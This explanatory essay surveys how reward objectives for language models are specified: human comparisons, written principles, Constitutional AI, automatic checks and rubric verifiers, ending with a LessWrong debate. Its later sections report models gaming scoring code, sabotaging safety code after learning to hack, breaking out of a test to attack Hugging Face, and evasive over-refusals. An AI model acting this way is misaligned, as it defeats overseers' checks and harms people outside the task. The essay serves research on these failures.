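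All of these methods also depend on showing raters responses they disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts, and three of the four had been selected to express different values. People differed widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy, and their answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

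Someone who tells a chatbot about a loss may want a reply that mentions faith, but comparisons can't reveal this if every response is secular. Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary set of four responses from one model included a traditional one only 15 percent of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60 percent. From comparisons of these responses, standard training methods could learn preferences that they had missed with responses from 21 models. GPT-4o classified the models' responses, and it had agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 percent of the time. The team collected and published 233,319 comparisons from the five countries this way. A developer can use such data to see where people disagree, but still has to decide how much weight to give each side.

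### Standards in place of preferences

Some critics object to using preferences as the target, however well developers measure them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is only a partial guide to what matters to them.

Another objection is that a single score assumes a person can compare any two options. Suppose someone can't decide whether a frank letter or a kind one would be better for a grieving friend. If the letters were exactly equal in value, correcting a spelling mistake in the frank one would make it the better of the two, but the person may remain undecided. A reward model has to give both letters a score, and training will favour whichever scores higher.

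Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, such as general assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. Comparisons would still be useful under this proposal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) restates their view that a rater's choice is best understood as a judgement about whether a response meets certain criteria in a particular setting. That description fits InstructGPT, whose raters followed OpenAI's written guidance.

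A standard can rule out sycophancy even if raters enjoy it. But people who disagree about A and B may also disagree about what a good assistant should do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favor negotiated agreement over adding up preferences, and they present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not as a decisive argument. Somebody still has to judge whether each response meets the agreed standard. If raters judge by comparing responses, the designer still has to make an assumption about their mistakes.

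## Written principles and automatic checks return to the reward

Designers can write down the standard an assistant is supposed to meet and use the text in training. Three laboratories did this between September 2022 and March 2023. They wrote their standards in English instead of formulas and relied on a trained model to decide whether a response complied.

DeepMind still used people as the original judges for its chatbot Sparrow. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules, including "Do not make statements which are threatening" and one against giving financial advice. Raters received one rule at a time, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. The team trained a reward model to predict these verdicts, then used it to train Sparrow alongside separate reward models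 for general preferences. When raters tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule, they succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Unlike a comparison between responses, a verdict on a named rule records what was wrong with a response. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and Glaese and colleagues wrote that the list needed substantial expansion before real-world use.

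### Constitutional AI, step by step

In December 2022, Anthropic handed the judgements about harm to a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to fix two faults in the company's earlier assistant. It often met controversial questions with a stock refusal, because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers. Its objective was also spread over tens of thousands of human labels, and nobody could summarise their combined effect. The new method took its guidance on harm from two lists of 16 principles, which the team called a constitution and had chosen "in a fairly ad hoc manner". It works as follows:

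1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful.
2. The same model criticises its answer under a principle picked at random from the first list.
3. It rewrites the answer in the light of the criticism. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, with a new random principle each time.
4. Supervised learning trains a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.
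5. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them under a principle from the second list.
6. A reward model learns from these AI comparisons about harm and from human comparisons about helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then trains the model from step 4 against it.

People wrote roughly 42,000 of the 182,831 prompts used for comparisons about harm, and a language model wrote the rest. An AI made one comparison for each prompt, and the team added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

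One test prompt was the question about stealing from a grocery shop, which InstructGPT had answered with practical advice. Anthropic's helpful model gave similar advice, then criticised it as unethical and rewrote it to discourage theft and suggest food banks. Later rounds changed little. The fourth criticism was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, presumably because that round used the principle about children. Many of the criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful. Large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first.

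In step 5 the feedback model doesn't have to commit itself. The team used the probabilities it gave to the two options as the label, so that $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ in the 2017 loss could be 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0. If the label for answer A is $p$, the reward model fits it exactly when

$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing between two responses, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. To match a label of 0.99, the reward model has to score one response 4.6 higher than the other, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The team therefore clamped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so that no single label required a gap larger than 0.41.

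Crowd workers then compared the models in conversation, about 10,000 times for helpfulness and 8,000 times for harmlessness. The constitutional models were rated significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels, and not much less helpful. They were also almost never evasive. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the earlier assistant declined to respond, while the constitutional one objected to the premise and discussed housing and treatment.

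The comparison isn't quite fair to human feedback. Anthropic told the workers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The workers whose labels trained the earlier kind of model weren't told this, and Bai and colleagues think those labels probably rewarded evasion. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better description of the task rather than the AI judge. New human labels under the new instruction would have separated the two effects, but the team didn't collect any.

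Too much training produced a familiar kind of failure. The model became harsh with users, or added stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to hostile prompts. The team rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy and overreactive answers, which seemed to help. Such a change is a patch, like subtracting points for a broken vase, but anyone can read it and it takes only a sentence to add. Changing the objective through human feedback may take thousands of new comparisons.

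### The text and its reader

One of Anthropic's principles favours the response closest to what someone like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi might say. This is similar to Ernest Davis's proposal to defer to a set of admirable dead people. Anthropic did not define "wise" or "ethical" for the feedback model, which had learned from its training text how people use those words.

A written principle can be short because the language model applying it fills in cases the principle doesn't mention. A model choosing the less harmful of two plans would probably count a shorted electrical socket against the plan that caused it, even though no principle mentions sockets. A written reward function has no model to fill in missing cases, so the function for the box-carrying robot gave no weight to the socket because it had no term for sockets.

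OpenAI also used a model to judge responses against written rules when training GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), some of the faults left by RLHF could arise when instructions to raters were underspecified. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-4 a multiple-choice rubric and had it sort responses into refusals in the desired style, refusals in a poor style, disallowed content and safe answers. These classifications provided an additional reward during RLHF for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests known to be safe, since an early version had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82 percent less often than GPT-3.5, but this figure reflects all of OpenAI's safety measures.

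*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), also from OpenAI, observes that careful instructions for human annotators are already a list of rules. In its simplified example, a refusal with a short apology scores 7, loses a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and drops to 1 if it contains disallowed content. OpenAI fitted a safety score to rules of this kind and combined it with a reward model trained only for helpfulness. This points system is close to a handwritten reward function, except that a language model is used to determine what counts as judgemental.

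The objective now depends on the model that applies the written criteria as well as on the criteria themselves. To measure how much, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had several models check the same medical answers against the same criteria, then compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

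| Model reading the criteria | Agreed with the panel | Gave credit the panel refused | Refused credit the panel gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% |

A laboratory that replaced the first model with the last would be training on a very different reward, even with the same specification. The errors also tend to be lenient, which matters because training makes whatever earns credit more common.

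### Answers that a program can mark

For some tasks, laboratories went back to rewards that a program computes. These verifiable rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the key or whether code passes its tests. From 2024, they became central to training reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) credits the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing how well verifiable rewards improve reasoning, and *PaperGym* (2026) calls them the dominant approach for doing so.

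GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the policy write a group of answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1, and six are wrong, with a reward of 0. Each right answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *PaperGym* points out that GRPO treats every token in an answer alike, so a faulty step in an answer that reaches the right number gets as much credit as a sound one.

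*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks verifiable whenever possible. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, and developers know exactly what they are rewarding. An answer key also avoids the fitting error behind the overoptimised summaries, and a confident tone doesn't affect the score.

The check is still a proxy, though, and someone has to choose it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even when an answer can be verified, someone must still decide what else to reward, such as style or length, and by how much. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, so it is a proxy for correct code, much as the CoastRunners score was a proxy for winning the race. The programming reward in the 2024 experiment on misleading raters was an automatic check of this kind,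 and training against it barely improved the programs.

### Rubrics for the rest

No program can mark a medical explanation or an essay. For these tasks, laboratories increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. A language model, called the verifier, decides whether a response meets each criterion. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is

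$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 5 points for naming the most likely cause and 3 for saying when to see a doctor, and subtracts 2 for recommending an unsafe dose. A response that names the cause, doesn't mention doctors and recommends no unsafe dose gets $(5 + 2)/10 = 0.7$ when the total is rescaled to between 0 and 1. It would get the same score if it also contained three false statements that the rubric doesn't cover.

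Current systems mix these methods. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) draws on technical reports from several laboratories. DeepSeek-V4's developers report using rubrics with a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's developers list criteria such as creativity and coherence for conversation and role-play. According to the survey, laboratories often document these practices only partially. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, an overall score and checks by program code into a single reward.

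Google DeepMind has applied the idea to the kind of task that reward models were first used for. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that acts in three-dimensional virtual worlds. The language model Gemini watches a video of each attempt, as contractors did in 2017, and scores it from 0 to 100 under a rubric, with 50 or more counting as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. The second criterion, a phrase in English, partly replaces the formulas that researchers had once tried to use for side effects.

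A fixed rubric, like a frozen reward model, can miss bad behavior that appears only as the policy changes. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a research assistant that searches the web and cites what it finds, uses rubrics that evolve during training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) returns to comparisons. It trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, and rewards both for predicting which of two responses a dataset marks as preferred. The resulting criteria are readable, but they are learned from preferences and inherit any mistakes in them.

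### Credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a policy with 7 billion parameters against their verifiers on medical and scientific questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier, and others used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models on the reference panel rejected.

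With the weak verifier, the share of newly earned credit that the policy didn't deserve rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

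The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They passed responses that met only half of a two-part criterion, gave credit for claims that were only implied, or accepted a statement on the right topic that lacked the specific point required. A better verifier therefore makes fewer errors, but not different ones. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two results may be compatible if scattered errors average out while a policy learns to exploit consistent ones.

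Even with the strong verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, while judges who assessed the same responses without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the weights in these rubrics were positive, so a response could gain by including more and lost nothing for padding or for an error that no criterion covered. As in the vase problem, the reward left out things that mattered. The judges were all language models, and the panel's verdicts matched those of human graders only about as well as human graders match each other, so the direction of these preferences is more certain than the exact rates.

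The team also found a warning sign in how likely the policy was, without seeing the rubric, to write the responses it had written with the rubric in view. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the verifier's score kept rising almost to the end. Developers who can't afford a panel could use this likelihood to decide when to stop training, although the evidence comes from only four main runs.

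### Reward hacking and scope violations in frontier models

Large commercial models exploit automatic checks too. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 exploited them in about 30 percent of its attempts at a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1 percent on a broader set of software tasks. METR thought the rates differed because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, o3 said no, so ignorance of the designers' intentions is a poor explanation for those attempts.

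*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* describes a smaller test with four scenarios, three of them adapted from work by METR and Palisade Research. Of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, o3 hacked most often, frequently even when its instructions forbade it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked more often than either the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the newer Claude Opus 4, so newer models did not always hack more. The ranking is tentative because a language model judged the results.

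Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., November 2025) studied what else a model learns when it learns to hack. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents about possible hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks from the company's own training, chosen because their checks were exploitable. As the model learned to hack, other bad behaviour that nobody had trained for also increased. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12 percent of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversation but not on many tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the other bad behaviour, though it still hacked. The study suggests that a mistake in one task's reward can affect behaviour far beyond that task, but it doesn't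 show how often this happens by accident, because the researchers supplied both the knowledge and the opportunity to hack.

A case from July 2026 bears on side effects. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that several models OpenAI was testing on a hacking evaluation broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents took part over six days, and some 1,200 exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board to work out how to get past the evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents as coordinating the attack on this board.

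Hugging Face, like the vase in the robot's path, was outside the task, and the agents harmed it while pursuing something else. The incident happened during testing, so we can't tell from it which reward in earlier training, if any, was at fault. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on the company for access. Still, these models were among the most capable of their time, and they went beyond the limits of the test despite whatever they had learned from human feedback, written principles and automatic checks.

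## The dispute over whether the specification problem was solved

A language model that can apply a written principle to cases the principle doesn't mention has some of the common sense that handwritten reward functions lacked. Since 2022, researchers have debated how much of the specification problem this solves. Most of the debate has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that hosts many of the older arguments about AI risk.

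### Asking a model what is good

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that much of the specification problem had been solved. He addressed the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He thinks GPT-4 was already close to achieving what he calls "value identification", which means obtaining an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good and usually get a sensible answer. He suggests that developers could put the same question to a later model that also handles images, and use its judgements as another machine's objective.

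Barnett argues that GPT-4 does more than understand human values. It gives its judgements openly, and it generally does what users mean rather than what they literally say. Nobody could use a system as a function if it understood human values but lied or said nothing. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. In his view, MIRI had presented two tasks as hard, obtaining the function and making a powerful system pursue it, and the first has turned out easier than MIRI suggested.

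Barnett defends average human judgement as a standard for a superintelligence, although it may seem low. He argues that Yudkowsky's story of the burning building required only the judgements the user would make, which are already in the user's brain.

Yudkowsky replied in the post's comments that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He wrote that wishes are complex and that developers have to get all that complexity into the AI's preferences, which is a different task from getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of such a machine but were never the main obstacle.

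Bensinger asked what problem consulting an AI about human values would solve, since a program could already consult a human. Another participant pointed out that a few lines of code could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good. Others objected that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could follow all of the system's reasoning.

The phone comparison understates the value of judgements that take little human effort. The 2016 agenda treated the effort needed for human checks as a problem in its own right, and a model that can judge every training episode removes much of it. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point, because a system can be trained on good judgements without adopting the goal behind them.

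### What the older texts say

Both sides quoted MIRI's earlier work, mainly its technical agenda, a 2016 paper by Soares on learning values, talks by Yudkowsky in 2016 and Soares in 2017, and an Arbital entry on value identification. In his talk, Yudkowsky told a fable about an AI built to produce smiles. The AI suggests injecting people with heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for drugs. It then plans to make people's brains produce their own opiates, realises that the programmers would object, and behaves reassuringly so that they won't change its goal. Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, and called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI.

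| Text | Evidence for Barnett | Evidence for MIRI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Technical agenda | Writing out people's full intentions for a machine is "implausible if not impossible" | A system that works out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them |
| Soares's paper | Extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task" | A machine that understands its designers' intentions may not act on them |
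| Yudkowsky's talk | The trouble starts with a badly chosen objective | The AI speaks English and foresees the programmers' objections |
| Soares's talk | The broom's objective omits things Mickey cares about | The optimiser must also be correctly connected to the objective |
| Arbital entry | A function that gives the value of any physical state "probably solves the whole problem" | The function must give people's true values, which may go beyond an average person's judgement |

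These texts support Barnett's claim that MIRI considered a good objective both important and hard to obtain. Several replies argued as if he had said the texts claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, but he never said that, and none of the texts makes that claim. Bensinger says that MIRI used "value specification" for a fairly small but nontrivial part of alignment. This is hard to reconcile with the Arbital entry, but it fits the agenda's position that understanding is not enough.

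The agenda also anticipated the solution that laboratories later adopted. It notes that nobody can program a rule for recognising cats, but a system can learn one from examples, and suggests that machines might learn values in the same way. But Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. The timing matters because developers can use a model's grasp of human values only if the model acquires it before becoming too powerful to control.

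In a note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky also points out that its example doesn't involve an AI. A later reviewer of Barnett's post still found it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI. A year after his post, Barnett regretted his careless wording and restated his point. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected designers to give an AI a goal that it would follow rigidly and literally, and that language models usually don't behave like that.

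Some of the disagreement was over what "human values" means. One commenter observed that Barnett meant what people say when asked, while MIRI meant what people would want after much more thought and knowledge. GPT-4 can report the first fairly well. Nobody has correct answers to compare against for the second, so it's unclear how anyone would check a model's account of it.

### The reward button

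In late 2022, a LessWrong user preparing a presentation on RLHF asked why the community was so divided about it. He thought it solved about 80 percent of outer alignment. He listed several remaining difficulties, including tasks that humans can't supervise and systems that exploit their raters. One example of such exploitation is a robot that only appeared to grasp an object, but he found it weak because the trick looked obvious to him in the animation.

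One reply was that RLHF made no progress on outer alignment, because it lets a person give rewards but doesn't specify when to give them. Reinforcement learning had been the standard example of the problem for a decade, and using human feedback as the reward is about as old as animal training.

The same commenter quoted an old warning from Yudkowsky about such a button. In that warning, the button works well as long as the AI can't outwit the person pressing it. Later, the AI has a reason to claim that the button has made it moral, whether or not that is true. Finally, a superintelligence turns all available matter into circuitry for pressing the button.

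Another participant measured progress by how hard a system can optimise a reward before the results go wrong. By that measure, RLHF improved on the rewards used for Atari or StarCraft, and better feedback would improve on it further. He thought the real question was whether a system could optimise such rewards hard enough to automate most alignment research without the results going wrong. His opponent granted that RLHF was probably better than a hard-coded reward and that making it work on large models had taken real engineering, but did not think this changed the basic problem. He considered debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, a more substantial idea.

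Comparing RLHF to a reward button fairly describes where the feedback comes from, but it leaves out the reward model, which made human feedback practical for large systems and also introduced errors that training can exploit. Both participants could therefore accept that RLHF was an improvement in degree, but they disagreed about whether such improvements would ever be enough to solve the specification problem.

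### Christiano's defence of the first step

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, explained in early 2023 that he had worked on it to pursue what he considered the simplest plausible approach to alignment. In this approach, people, perhaps with AI assistance, judge a model's actions by their expected consequences and train the model towards actions they rate highly. He expected simple versions to have problems because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well only until it could do serious harm before anyone corrected it.

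Christiano recalls that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so few were interested in these deeper problems. More ambitious schemes, such as recursive reward modeling, also have to learn from expensive judgements, so someone first had to make the basic method work. Christiano had considered using artificial feedback in the first project, but Amodei persuaded him to use people from the start.

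He gave two reasons why failures of RLHF would be useful. First, a researcher who warns about a failure nobody has seen, in a method nobody has built, will convince few people. Second, researchers can study a working system to see which problems remain. Much of the older alignment research addressed problems that human feedback already solves and neglected the important ways human feedback fails.

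Critics replied that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up a dangerous technology. One critic estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded more because of its simple interface and easy access. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Neither estimate can be tested, because nobody can rerun those years without RLHF.

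Critics also worried that human feedback would hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without human feedback, or deliberately use weak judges and check the results with stronger ones. Wen and colleagues did something close to the latter in their 2024 experiment on misled raters. Their result supports Christiano's claim that failures would be informative, though it doesn't show that anyone will find a remedy in time.

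He did not claim that RLHF solved alignment, and warned against treating progress on one as progress on the other.

### Good judgement under pressure

Barnett's evidence comes from questions about outcomes that people can easily imagine, but an optimiser may find outcomes that no one has thought to ask about.

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* (2023) retells a story from Christiano about an OpenAI model that was trained with a reward for positive sentiment and came to describe a wedding party in response to every prompt. Each description may have deserved its high score, since weddings are cheerful, and the repetition was visible only across many prompts. A judge that scores one text at a time can't penalise that repetition. A language model used as the judge might say, if asked, that not every story should turn into a wedding, but this opinion would not affect training if the model only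 scored individual texts.

One commenter defending language models asked at what point a more intelligent system would stop understanding that people value many things. People already know that pursuing one value at the expense of all others is bad, and a model trained on their writing learns this too. This is a good argument against the picture of AI as a literal-minded genie, but it assumes that the system acts on what it has learned. Current assistants also provide limited evidence about heavy optimisation, because laboratories restrict how far they train models against a learned reward.

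Soares conceded that he doesn't think learning values is especially hard if developers can use indirection, which means telling a system to do what careful people would want instead of describing what that is. He guessed that this was broadly the right way to handle the difficulty of describing goodness to a computer. But he would base the system's goal on what careful people themselves would want, not on a language model's picture of them, because small errors in how that picture represents their ethical reasoning could grow into large differences in the final recommendations.

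Specifying a goal indirectly still requires people who can recognise good work, and a superhuman system may produce plans whose consequences they can't follow. Christiano hoped to address this by using AI to improve human judgement. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), argues that using AI to help supervise AI is unlikely to help with the kind of system he expects to replace today's. If he is right, success with language models would be little evidence that people can supervise those later systems.

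### An agent that runs past the coin

Even with a perfect judge, training may produce a system that earns the reward while pursuing something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a single route.

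The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its abilities but applied them to the wrong goal, which the researchers called goal misgeneralisation. The reward function correctly rewarded getting the coin in both settings. But getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour one goal over the other.

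In a second game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could never use.

Moving the coin in some of the training levels greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun. This remedy is practical, but designers can use it only if they first recognize which two goals the training levels fail to distinguish. The lava example in *Inverse Reward Design* raised the same difficulty.

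These agents learned from scratch and had no prior idea of what a coin was. A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about what people want, which might make the intended goal easier for training to find. One reply to Barnett explains why that may not be enough. Suppose that training tends to settle on simple goals, and that each extra bit needed to describe a goal $g$, given the system's knowledge of the world $W$, halves its chance:

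$$P(g) \propto 2^{-K(g \mid W)}.$$

Here $K(g \mid W)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal $g$ for a system that already has the knowledge $W$. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and a rival that earns the same reward takes 20, the rival is favoured by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. More knowledge might shorten the descriptions to 15 and 5 bits, but the odds would stay the same. It helps only if it shortens the description of the intended goal more than those of its rivals. The odds therefore depend on the difference between these lengths, and nobody can yet measure the lengths for a real model.

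Another version of this worry came up in the same discussion. A false belief tends to make a system worse at many tasks, so training for competence corrects it. A wrong goal need not make a system worse at astrophysics or economics. Developers can reward good conduct as directly as they reward correct facts, which works when the wrong goal leads to bad conduct in training. But a system that behaves well only because it expects to benefit later would earn the same reward as one with the right goal.

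Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that a system can know what honesty is without being motivated by it. But current models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, and he thinks this makes their motivations more likely to form around those concepts. MIRI's agenda had compared AI with people, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway. Carlsmith answers that evolution could not have pointed human motives directly at genetic fitness, presumably because early humans had no such concept. His argument weakens the comparison with evolution, but he claims only that such motivations are more likely, and training can still settle on the wrong one of two available goals, as it did in CoinRun.

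### What would count as evidence

The participants named few observations that would change their minds. Barnett came closest to proposing a clear test. He didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron or similar tasks, and he offered to bet that they would soon distinguish good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people. Frequent failures of either kind would be evidence against his view.

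One commenter on his side of the dispute imagined a robot, built between 2024 and 2029, that cleans a room well, breaks no vases and lets its owner switch it off. The commenter thought such a robot should count as substantial progress on what people had called the alignment problem, but doubted that everyone on LessWrong would agree.

Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to propose indirect approaches like those alignment researchers later suggested. He wrote that success would be some evidence of deep original thought about values, but would be only loosely related to the ability he cared about.

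Vojta Kovarik, who largely agreed with MIRI, accepted in the same discussion that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but doubted that this would survive strong optimisation. He offered a more practical test, saying he would become more optimistic if developers could make a model resist jailbreaks without separate filters on its input or output.

Yudkowsky's position is harder to test before a superintelligence exists, because he expected any such system to predict human judgements well. So far, he had counted the central role of language models as a small point in favour of success, because plain language might become essential to how an AI thinks. He considered the opacity of deep learning a much larger point against.

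Christiano considered it a completely open empirical question how likely a system was to learn to deceive its trainers despite simple countermeasures. He thought the existing arguments made the deception plausible but could not justify being 90 percent confident in it rather than 50 percent. He therefore wanted researchers to try to produce small, controlled examples of such deception.

OpenAI's o3 later cheated in METR's tests even though it could say that users would not want this, which favours MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring. But this does not refute Barnett's claim that a usable value function exists, because the automatic scoring in METR's tests did not use o3's opinion of its own conduct. A better test would train a coding agent with a reward that includes a capable model's judgement of whether the user would approve, then give the agent chances to cheat that the judge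 can't see.
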